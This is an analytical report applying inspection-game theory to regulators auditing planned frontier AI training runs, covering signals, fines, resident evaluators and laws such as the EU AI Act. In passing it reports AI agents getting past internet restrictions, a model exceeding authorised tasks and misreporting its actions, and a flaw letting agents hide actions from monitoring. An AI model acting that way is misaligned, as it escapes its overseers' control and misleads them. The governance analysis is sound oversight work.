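The regulator compensates for missed cases by running the program more often, until it runs it almost every time. If more than two-thirds of cases are missed, the agent gains by misbehaving even when the regulator always runs the program, so the regulator refuses.

In the inspection game, a run that the agent recognises counts as a missed violation. Violations can still be deterred at the same miss rates as before, up to 80% under the strong penalty and 20% under the weak one. If the weak-penalty agent recognises 30% of runs and each run costs 0.1, it violates 41% of the time, about twice as often as when the regulator cannot run it.

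## Applying the model to audits of planned training runs

A regulator can test a finished AI model before approving it, but some dangers arise during training. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a September 2026 report that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an AI agent got past the company's internet restrictions. To prevent such incidents, a regulator needs to know about a training run before it starts. In this inspection game, the agent is the company training the model, called the developer here.

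No published work seems to model a regulator that buys advance information about a training run, but several recent works apply inspection games to related problems. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* models one program that solves tasks and another that audits it. A larger penalty for the solver lowers the audit rate and leaves the solver's behaviour unchanged, as in the basic game. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model. The auditor starts with some free information about the model, for example from official registries, but this information does not reveal what the company has decided to do.

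*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 data controls and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and a 69% chance over three annual audits. Repeated audits help with controls that stay in place for years, but a training run may end before the second audit.

### The parts of the model in a training run

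| Part of the model | In a training run |
|---|---|
| Plan | The computing power, data, reinforcement learning and safeguards that the developer has settled on |
| Response policy | What the developer will do if the model crosses a danger threshold |
| Violation | A run that breaks a rule, for example by starting without a required safety assessment |
| Signal | Notifications, documents, interviews, whistleblowers, resident evaluators, chip and power records |
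| Price of the signal (k) | Staff time, fees and rewards |
| Inspection | A check that establishes the facts early enough to stop the run |
| Gain from a violation (b) | An earlier release, or savings on safety work |
| Loss from an inspected violation (f) | A fine, wasted computing power, lost customers |

(Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and the process rewards good results.)

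The response policy matters because a run can look harmless at the start and become dangerous later. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing, reports two examples from OpenAI's safety guidelines of September 2026. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety argument for a run, OpenAI must start a plan for pausing all the affected runs. A regulator watching an uneventful run would learn nothing about whether the company would follow either rule. It would have to examine the software that triggers the pause, or ask the people who could override it.

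The rule is the hardest part of the model to specify. The model assumes that both sides know what counts as a violation, but the laws now in force mostly require developers to disclose information and manage risks, and do not list prohibited training runs.

### Evidence from chips and from people

Large runs need many specialised chips, so several proposals for checking them start with the hardware. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a system with three parts:

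1. Chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training.
2. The developer keeps records that prove how it produced the snapshots.
3. Governments monitor the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

An inspector retrieves the snapshots and records later, so they show what the chips have already done and are part of the inspection in the inspection game. Only the chip supply provides evidence before a run, and it shows what a developer could do, which may differ greatly from what the developer intends to do.

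Later proposals are meant to detect forbidden runs with less access to the developer's secrets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests ignoring data centres that are too small for a large run. At larger ones, inspectors could repeat part of the work that the developer declared, or use general measurements from the chips to classify the workload. But small data centres may not stay harmless, because developers are getting better at spreading one run across several sites. Classification also works only after a run has started, though that might still be early enough to prevent most of the harm.

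*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds tracking chips through their built-in software and surveilling smugglers and repair shops. It treats software tracking only as a supplement, because owners could decline the update. It also proposes interviews, which international inspectors would use mainly to spot-check what governments report.

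Inspectors can learn about intentions from people that they cannot learn from hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how employees could report a violation without their employer finding out. They would visit a building that the inspectors control, and every visit would last equally long so that its length would not reveal who had reported something. The report also discusses rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines their tips contribute to, and it reported awarding $600 million in 2023.

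### What the law provides before a run

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. A developer must notify the European Commission if its model meets the criteria for "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of when "it becomes known that it will be met". Developers can know before training ends that they will cross the threshold because they allocate computing power in advance, according to a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya.

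The notice can still arrive after the run has begun. A developer that sets its computing budget the day before training starts can train for nearly two weeks before the notice is due. The notice only has to show that the model meets the condition, so it need not describe the data, the reinforcement learning or the safeguards. Because the developer writes the notice, a regulator cannot treat it as an independent report on the plan.

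Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request documents (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). But the Act covers models that developers place on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. These powers may therefore not cover a developer that keeps a new model for internal use, even if the model is dangerous.

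California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a general framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The framework is a kind of response policy, but it does not include notice of particular runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for both SB 53 and the EU Act, applies to models the company has released and only in some cases to those it uses internally. New York's RAISE Act similarly relies on published safety protocols and on incident reports, which are due within 72 hours.

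California has since added two laws on auditors. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that one sets standards for organisations that verify AI systems and the other creates a register of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to accept evaluators inside the company.

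### What developers have promised

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic's arrangement could produce something like an advance signal. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), six researchers from METR, a non-profit AI evaluator, received company computers, office space and internal tools. Staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot block publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

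OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall well short of the pledge, because the projects are brief and the evaluators can talk only to certain people. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Apollo Research will examine whether past training rewarded models for working against their developer. Both projects ask useful questions, but about runs that have already taken place. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is what a regulator would most want to know about the next run.

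OpenAI's proposal for safety cases is more relevant to plans. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued for requiring such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Bu reports that a colleague outside the team must write a dissenting report, and that each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check the argument.

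By November 18, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as part of the company's process. A regulator could ask for a copy before a run. Both the safety case and the dissenting report would contain far more information about the plan than a notice under Article 52, but no law obliges OpenAI to hand them over or to stop the run if a regulator disagrees.

| Instrument | Before a run | During or after a run | Legal penalty |
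|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice of a large model, in some cases | Documents and evaluations | Up to 3% of turnover |
| California's SB 53 | General safety framework | Release and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | General safety protocol | Incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Conversations with staff | Public reports | None |
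| Evaluators at OpenAI | Little | Public reports on some topics | None |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Safety argument and dissent | Investigations of incidents | None |

### Proposals from November 2026

Several proposals would move the checks earlier. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments before developers train advanced models. According to Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, he also wanted the law to forbid training more capable systems that do not meet matching safety standards. This ban would supply the rule that the inspection game needs.

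Anthropic also delayed its own next training run by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) adds that the company would extend the delay if safety or security had not improved enough by January. Anthropic therefore announced its response policy in advance, although only the company decides how much improvement is enough.

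On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before building systems beyond agreed limits. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that the limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity has obvious weaknesses as a signal for regulators. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning.

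Documents that a developer writes about itself can also mislead. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that would be hard for a determined company to game. Independent audits and penalties for departing from the report would help, because without them a developer could describe a safe run and start a different one.

These ideas are not yet law. President Trump called the White House Accord, which six technology companies signed in September, "morally binding", but Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that it is not legally enforceable. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to avoid a filibuster, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House. He thinks narrower measures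 have better prospects, including whistleblower protection, which would give regulators another source of signals.

### What a fine of 3% can deter

The deterrence threshold is b/(b + f), so it depends on the ratio of the gain from a violation, b, to the penalty, f. Suppose the penalty is the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover. If a violation is worth 1% of turnover, or about four days' sales, the regulator has to inspect 25% of violations to deter it. The threshold rises to 50% if the violation is worth 3% of turnover, or about eleven days' sales, and to 80% if it is worth 12%, or about six weeks' sales.

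These gains are hypothetical, because there seems to be no public estimate of what a developer would earn by breaking a training rule. The value of a head start probably varies a lot with how close the developer's competitors are, and a six-week delay in training does not simply cost six weeks of sales.

| Gain from the violation, as a share of turnover | 1% | 3% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold with a fine of 3% | 25% | 50% | 80% |
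| Threshold with a fine of 1.5% | 40% | 67% | 89% |
| Threshold with a fine of 3%, if the developer keeps the gain | 33% | 100% | none |

The second row assumes half the fine because 3% is the maximum, and a developer that expects to pay less is harder to deter. The third row matters more because the inspection game assumes that a developer loses its gain when the regulator inspects, as it would if the regulator stopped the run. If the regulator fines the developer only after it has trained and sold the model, a violation worth 12% still leaves a profit of 9%, so even certain detection does not deter it. In this case, the power to stop a run is a stronger deterrent than the fine.

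The penalties in California and New York are too small to deter much by themselves. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of turnover. Even if an inspection cancelled the gain from a violation, the regulator would have to inspect 99% of violations to deter one worth 1% of turnover. Other losses, such as wasted computing power or customers who leave, would lower the required inspection rate, and they are the only deterrent under the voluntary pledges.

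### How accurate the signal has to be

If the threshold is 25% or 50%, any signal that is better than a coin toss and worth its price will lower violations. If the threshold is 80%, the signal has to detect more than 80% of planned violations to lower them.

The inspection that follows can also miss violations. If a signal flags 90% of violations and the audit then misses one in five of those, as in the data audit described above, the regulator catches only 72%. This meets the two lower thresholds but not the highest.

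The next table compares sources when the fine is 3% and the developer loses its gain. It uses the same costs for the regulator as the running examples, 1 for an inspection and 5 for the damage from an uninspected violation, with a price of 0.1 for each source. These costs are arbitrary, so only the pattern carries over to training runs. (The regulator's costs need not be in the same units as the developer's gains, because each side compares only its own payoffs.)

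| Violation rate, by gain from the violation | 1% | 3% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Signal that is 70% accurate | 12.9% | 12.9% | 31.6% |
| Signal that is 90% accurate | 5.4% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| Source that gives the true answer 40% of the time and is otherwise silent | 6.3% | 20% | 20% |

### Penalties before weak signals

The 70% signal reduces violations when they are worth 1% or 3% of turnover but increases them when they are worth 12%. In that case the regulator should raise the penalty first. A fine above about 5.1% of turnover would bring the threshold below 70%, so the same signal would reduce violations. If the law caps fines at 3%, the regulator needs a better signal or the power to impose other losses, such as a ban on releasing the model.

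*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends the opposite order, improving detection before raising fines, because automated checks cost almost nothing to repeat. In its formula, a company complies if the cost of compliance is less than the chance of detection multiplied by what the company stands to lose. Doubling the chance of detection has the same effect as doubling the loss, so the preference for detection comes from its lower cost. That may well be right for routine data controls. For training runs, the danger is a detection method that is good enough to be worth buying but too weak to deter violations, and a low price increases that danger.

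This bears on who pays for resident evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, directly. If regulators could use such reports without paying, they would always be tempted to rely on them, whether or not the reports were accurate enough. (The arrangement may also affect what the evaluator is willing to report.)

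### Sources that admit what they do not know

A source that says nothing when it has no information is usually better for the regulator than one that guesses. In the table, the silent source does better than the matching 70% signal when violations are worth 1% or 12% of turnover.

When the fine is 3% of turnover, the 70% signal reduces violations but the silent source does not, because it reveals only 40% of them and the threshold is 50%. To reduce violations with a silent source, the regulator would have to find one that answers more than half the time or raise the fine above 4.5% of turnover.

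Whistleblowers are an example of a source that is often silent. They may come forward only when they have seen something, although some will be mistaken. Rewards could bring more of them forward, but a developer can afford to pay more for silence. If the fine is 3% of turnover, a reward of 30% of the fine, the largest share that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays, would be 0.9% of turnover. A developer whose violation is worth 12% of turnover would pay up to 15% to keep it hidden. However, people also report for reasons other than money, and a large run involves many people whom the developer would have to keep quiet.

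Evaluators can work in a similar way if they report what they could not check. Under Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI, Apollo's reports will list the questions it could not assess, and it may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. A regulator could then inspect the parts of a run that the evaluators did not see, which it could not do if the report gave only an overall verdict of safe or unsafe. A classifier that labels every data centre as compliant or suspicious has the same drawback, unless it also reports how confident it is.

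### Committing in advance

The regulator gains most if it can commit to buying information and acting on it. The next table gives the cost of deterring every violation under the same assumptions.

| Average cost to the regulator, by gain from the violation | 1% | 3% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections without a signal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| With the 70% signal | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| With the source that answers 40% of the time | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

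When a regulator can commit, even the weak signal saves it money at every threshold, and the silent source is always the cheaper of the two. Such a regulator therefore has less need to raise penalties before buying information.

A law could create this commitment by requiring an independent report on every planned run above a certain size, and by fixing how often inspectors must examine a run whatever the report concludes. Anthropic compares its resident evaluators to the examiners whom bank supervisors place inside large banks, but having evaluators inside a company guarantees only that someone has information. Evaluators who were right 70% of the time would not deter a violation worth 12% of turnover, even if every company had them, unless inspectors also examined some runs that the evaluators had not flagged.

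## Where the assumptions fail for training runs

The results so far rest on eight assumptions that hold only partly or not at all for training runs. They are listed below, starting with those whose failure undermines the most theory. Without a clear rule, there is no inspection game. If a developer doesn't know its own plan or doesn't keep to it, the basic game still applies, but advance information loses much of its value. The same can happen if the source is biased. If players have not reached equilibrium, the predicted rates are wrong, but most effects still go in the predicted direction. Unknown accuracy of the information, racing between developers and repeated play mainly change what the regulator should do.

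### A violation is a clear yes or no

The game assumes that the inspector can establish whether a training run broke the rule. Anthropic had trouble writing rules that allow this even for itself. Its early safety policies set capability levels in advance and required stricter safeguards once a model reached them. Anthropic (2026) explains that these levels proved "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.

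Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers for a strong argument that they have contained a risk, instead of a fixed list of controls. It acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what makes a good risk assessment.

Suppose the rule is so vague that inspectors misjudge some share of the runs they inspect, in both directions. They punish that share of compliant developers and clear the same share of violators. The inspection rate needed for deterrence then rises quickly:

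| Share of inspected runs misjudged | 0 | 10% | 15% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate needed, strong penalty | 20% | 24% | 27% | 31% | 71% |
| Inspection rate needed, weak penalty | 80% | 91% | 98% | impossible | impossible |

Under the weak penalty, deterrence fails completely once inspectors misjudge more than one run in six. Under the strong penalty, deterrence holds at higher error rates, but inspectors' mistakes hurt compliant developers more. When inspectors misjudge 20% of runs, a compliant developer loses an average of 0.25 per run because it is sometimes wrongly punished.

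A vague rule also produces false alarms before any inspection. If a source reports a developer's plans correctly 90% of the time but interprets the rule differently from the inspector in one case out of five, its accuracy falls to 74%, just as if a fifth of plans changed. Violations in the strong-penalty example therefore again rise from 8.1% to 14.3%. The source also flags 26% of compliant runs instead of 10%, and the share of "violate" signals that are correct falls from 44% to 32%.

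A regulator can avoid much of this by writing rules about conduct instead of risk. In November 2026, OpenAI described training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach. An inspector can check whether a cluster is connected to the internet much more easily than whether a model is dangerous. However, a developer can obey all such rules and still produce a dangerous model.

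If the rule has to be based on risk, it should err on the strict side. If inspectors caught every violation but also punished 30% of compliant developers, the weak penalty would still deter violations at an inspection rate of 85%. Anthropic did this with its own models, applying the stricter safeguards whenever it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

### The agent knows its own policy

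A source can only report a decision that somebody has already made. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, then shelved it in late September because of its own test results. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model went beyond the tasks it was authorised to do and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. In early September, a perfectly accurate source would have reported that the release was going ahead.

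OpenAI was also unsure about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It decided on August 7 that the model might have reached its "Critical" level of cyber capability, but confirmed this in *Path to Astra* (2026) only on September 1, after more evaluations. Between those dates, even the developer did not know which of its rules applied.

In the harder cases, the model does something that nobody at the company intended. In one, which led to OpenAI's September pause, an agent in training reached a public chatbot on September 20, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general counts 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control.

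Penalties and signals about plans do little against such accidents. Suppose 10% of the runs a developer plans to keep within the rules break them anyway, and, for simplicity, that the developer neither gains nor loses from these accidents. With the 90% signal and the strong penalty, the total violation rate is 16.2%, twice the 8.1% without accidents, and more than half of the violations are unplanned. Even a free and perfect report of the developer's plans would leave a rate of 10%. If more than 20% of the runs planned to follow the rules broke them, the regulator would do best to inspect every run and would not need the signal.

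The theory still applies to a developer's response policy, which is what it plans to do if a model fails its tests. In August, OpenAI could not know how GPT-6.1 Astra would behave in tests, but it could know what it would do if the model failed. That information would have been more useful to a regulator than a release date. Accidents also depend on precautions, which the developer chooses. If a rule requires specific precautions, part of the accident problem becomes one of planned violations again, because a developer can plan to skip them.

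A stated response policy can still fail to predict the actual response. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out a procedure for its most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. According to Mint, the monitoring system in the September incident raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The alert may not have been in the most serious category, in which case the procedure did not apply. But a regulator would want to see drills or records of past alerts before relying on the written policy.

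### The plan is fixed when the signal arrives

Even a developer that knows its plan may change it between the report and the run. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The February 2026 version dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

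Anthropic lists three later versions of the policy, from April 2, April 29 and May 26, whereas the version before the rewrite had lasted nine months. The policy requires Anthropic to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

OpenAI's plans for its most advanced training changed four times in about six weeks:

| Change of plan | When it took effect | When OpenAI announced it |
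|---|---|---|
| Largest reinforcement learning run put on hold | by August 18 | August 18 |
| Run restarted | August 28 | September 1 |
| Training of the most capable models paused | after September 20 | September 25 |
| Training resumed | October 1 | October 23 |

The last row comes from The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks in October, anyone who relied on OpenAI's public statements would have believed that the company was not training its most capable models.

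None of these changes was a violation, but they show how quickly a correct report can go out of date. This makes the signal less accurate about what the developer finally does, as happens when plans change for reasons unrelated to the regulator. The direction of the changes also matters. With the weak penalty, a signal that is 90% accurate and costs 0.1 keeps violations at 5.4% if plans never change.

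- If a fifth of compliant runs were still planned as violations when the source looked, violations rise to 9.3%. The regulator wastes some inspections on developers that have become more careful.
- If a fifth of violations were still planned as compliant runs, the signal catches only 74% of violations. This is below the deterrence threshold, and violations rise to 41%.

OpenAI's two pauses made its plans more cautious, whereas Anthropic's rewrite weakened a commitment. A regulator that can impose only weak penalties should worry mostly about changes that remove a precaution. It could require developers to give notice of those changes while leaving them free to stop a run at any time.

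Many of the changes also had visible causes, such as a security incident or competitors' behaviour, and a response policy can take these into account, as the appendix to Anthropic's policy does. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will match their precautions, delaying if necessary. A regulator that knows this needs to watch the competitors as well as Anthropic. But according to the policy, Anthropic will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies and will have to use its judgement. An outsider therefore could not predict its choice with much confidence.

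Developers sometimes volunteer their changes of plan. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the model. Developers are least likely to volunteer this kind of information when they plan something the government would object to.

### The source of the signal is neutral

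The basic model assumes that the source's mistakes are honest. But a source that depends on the developer has a reason to err in the developer's favour, and the best evidence on how much this matters comes from pollution control.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan report a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the existing system, each plant chose and paid its own environmental auditor. The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system with four changes:

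1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
3. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the heaviest polluters.

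The old auditors flagged at most 12% of violations (7 out of 59), which is too few to deter an agent in the inspection game even under the strong penalty, where the threshold is 20%. If the new system cut missed violations in particle readings by the same 80%, the auditors would flag about 82%, just enough to deter an agent under the weak penalty. The experiment changed all four conditions together, at least in the second year, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed.

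*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined almost 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit or when they had visited the same factory before. The study was observational, so other differences between the factories may explain part of the pattern. But the finding about repeat visits is relevant to evaluators who work inside an AI company for months.

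AI companies choose their own evaluators, so in some ways their arrangement is closer to Gujarat's old system than to its new one. Anthropic's policy on outside reviewers for its risk reports excludes anyone with a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. It also advises against teams whose success depends entirely on working with such companies. These criteria are sensible, but Anthropic applies them itself. ITPro reports that Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, will write primarily for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish its findings.

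Some evaluators have nevertheless criticised developers in public. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, disclosed several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The two organisations also said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes. A non-profit whose reputation depends on candour may have better incentives than an auditor in Gujarat whose next contract depended on giving a passing grade.

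The theory can accommodate a biased source if the regulator knows how biased it is, because bias makes the source miss more often. The Gujarat reforms suggest that a regulator could reduce bias by assigning evaluators to companies at random, paying them from a common fund and repeating some of their work. Random assignment would be difficult at present because few organisations are qualified.

### The players reach equilibrium

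In the mixed equilibrium, the agent's violation rate and the regulator's inspection rate each depend only on the other side's payoffs, so heavier penalties do not reduce violations. People in laboratory experiments depart somewhat from this prediction.

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, tested a game with the same structure as the inspection game, in which the first player wants to match the second player's choice and the second wants to avoid a match. When the payoffs were symmetrical, 48% of first players chose the top row, close to the predicted 50%. Goeree and Holt then quadrupled the first player's prize for one of the matches. The prediction was still 50%, but 96% of first players chose the row with the larger prize. Among second players, 16% chose the column that offered that prize, close to the predicted 12.5%.

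People react to their own payoffs much more than the equilibrium predicts. Rauhut (2009) found the same in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, a laboratory inspection game in which participants could steal and inspectors could pay to catch them. Heavier punishment reduced inspections, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced theft, contrary to the theory. In *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues compared fines for workers caught shirking with bonuses for workers found to comply. The theory predicts that a bonus paid by the employer will increase shirking, because it makes inspections more expensive. The fines deterred shirking, but the bonuses had a much weaker effect than predicted.

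*Quantal Response Equilibria for Normal Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) offers a way to model such behaviour. Players choose better options more often, but not always, and each side anticipates the other's mistakes. The table applies this to the two running examples, with the same signals and prices as before. A careful player picks one option 2.7 times as often as another if it is worth 0.2 more, while a careless player needs a difference of 1 to favour it as strongly.

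| Violation rate | Strong penalty, no signal | Strong penalty, 90% signal | Weak penalty, no signal | Weak penalty, 70% signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equilibrium | 20% | 8.1% | 20% | 31.6% |
| Careful players | 16% | 5% | 27% | 32% |
| Careless players | 19% | 12% | 49% | 52% |

The main result that fails is the claim that penalties do not matter. Among careless players, the weak penalty leads to more than twice as many violations as the strong one. The good signal still reduces violations and the poor signal still increases them, though the poor signal now adds fewer.

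Laboratory games usually use students and small stakes, and an AI company with lawyers and forecasters may calculate more carefully than they do. But people in many experiments play dozens of rounds and can learn from them, whereas a developer plans few frontier runs and the rules change between them. Advice that requires only one side to respond sensibly, such as the deterrence threshold, is therefore safer than advice that requires a full equilibrium. The threshold requires only that the developer respond sensibly to the chance of inspection it expects.

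### Accuracy and payoffs are known

Nobody has measured how accurately an evaluator can predict a developer's next training run. A regulator might know only that the accuracy is, for example, between 60% and 90%.

If both sides are equally uncertain about the signal's accuracy, only the average matters, because each side's expected payoff changes in proportion to the accuracy. With an average of 75%, both would act as if the signal were exactly 75% accurate. Under the weak penalty and at a price of 0.1, the violation rate would be 37%, even though there is a good chance that the signal is accurate enough to deter violations.

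One option for a regulator in this position is to raise the penalty until even the lowest plausible accuracy is enough. In the weak-penalty example, f would have to rise from 1 to about 2.7 to lower the threshold to 60%.

If the regulator can commit to a policy, it can also plan for the worst case. It would buy the signal in half the cases and inspect outright in the other half, which catches at least 80% of violations even if the signal is only 60% accurate. This policy costs 0.75 if the accuracy turns out to be 60% and 0.60 if it is 90%. Both are less than the 0.80 that commitment costs without a signal. However, a regulator that knew the accuracy was 90% would spend only 0.18. Under the weak penalty, learning how accurate the signal is can therefore be worth almost as much as the signal itself.

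Measuring accuracy through random inspections would take too long. The regulator would need about 80 known violations to estimate a hit rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points. Finding that many would take about 250 random inspections at the violation rate in the weak-penalty example, probably many more than the number of frontier training runs in a year.

Staged violations would be quicker. A developer could agree to plant false evidence of a forbidden run, and the regulator could count how often the evaluators noticed. OpenAI says it already tests its own defences in a similar way, by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or contact agents they should have no access to. Staged violations may be easier to notice than real ones that someone is trying to hide, so the result would be an upper limit on accuracy.

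The payoffs are uncertain too. A developer gains from a violation partly by saving on safety. OpenAI, for example, estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of computing power for the models it monitors. The value of getting ahead of competitors is much harder to estimate.

The damage from a violation could be enormous, but this changes the theory less than one might expect. Suppose d is 500 instead of 5. Without a signal, the equilibrium violation rate falls from 20% to 0.2%, because the regulator is now willing to inspect at a much lower probability of violation. At these no-signal rates, the value of a 90% signal rises only from 0.64 to 0.80. A signal can never be worth more than the cost of an inspection, since the regulator can always inspect instead. Under the weak penalty, the 70% signal still does harm and doubles the violation rate to 0.4%.

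These results depend on the regulator knowing that the damage is large. If it believes that d is 5 and everyone behaves accordingly, an uninspected violation still occurs 16% of the time in the strong-penalty example. If the true damage is 500, the average damage from these violations is 80 instead of 0.8. The results also require inspections to prevent the harm completely. If an inspected violation still caused 1% of the damage of 500, it would be as harmful as an uninspected violation in the original examples.

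With commitment, the regulator can work out how often to inspect without knowing the damage, but it still has to be confident that the damage is large enough to justify the cost.

### Developers and governments act independently

The model treats a developer's gain from a violation as fixed, but AI companies are racing each other. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it called the situation a collective action problem. If one developer stopped while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. InfoCom reports a similar complaint from OpenAI, which says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other developers use comparable standards.

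Suppose two developers each gain 1 from an uninspected violation if the other complies and 4 if the other also violates, and a violator loses 1 if caught. The deterrence threshold is 50% when the rival complies and 80% when it violates. A regulator that always buys a 70% accurate signal and is committed to following it catches 70% of violations. If both developers expect the other to comply, each would lose 0.4 on average by violating, so both comply. If both expect the other to violate, each would gain 0.5 on average by violating, so both violate. The same signal can therefore deter both developers or neither, depending on what they expect of each other.

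The regulator could guarantee compliance by catching 80% of violations at both companies. An order of priority, like the one for tax collection, takes fewer resources. If the regulator announces that it will catch slightly more than 80% of violations at one company, catching slightly more than 50% is enough at the other.

In the inspection game, only the regulator sees the report, but when developers are racing, publishing it could also help. A developer that would rather be careful could see that its competitors were being careful too. Anthropic's conditional promise to match its competitors' precautions requires this kind of evidence. Publishing a report that a competitor planned to violate would instead discourage care, so the regulator might want to act on such a report before releasing it.

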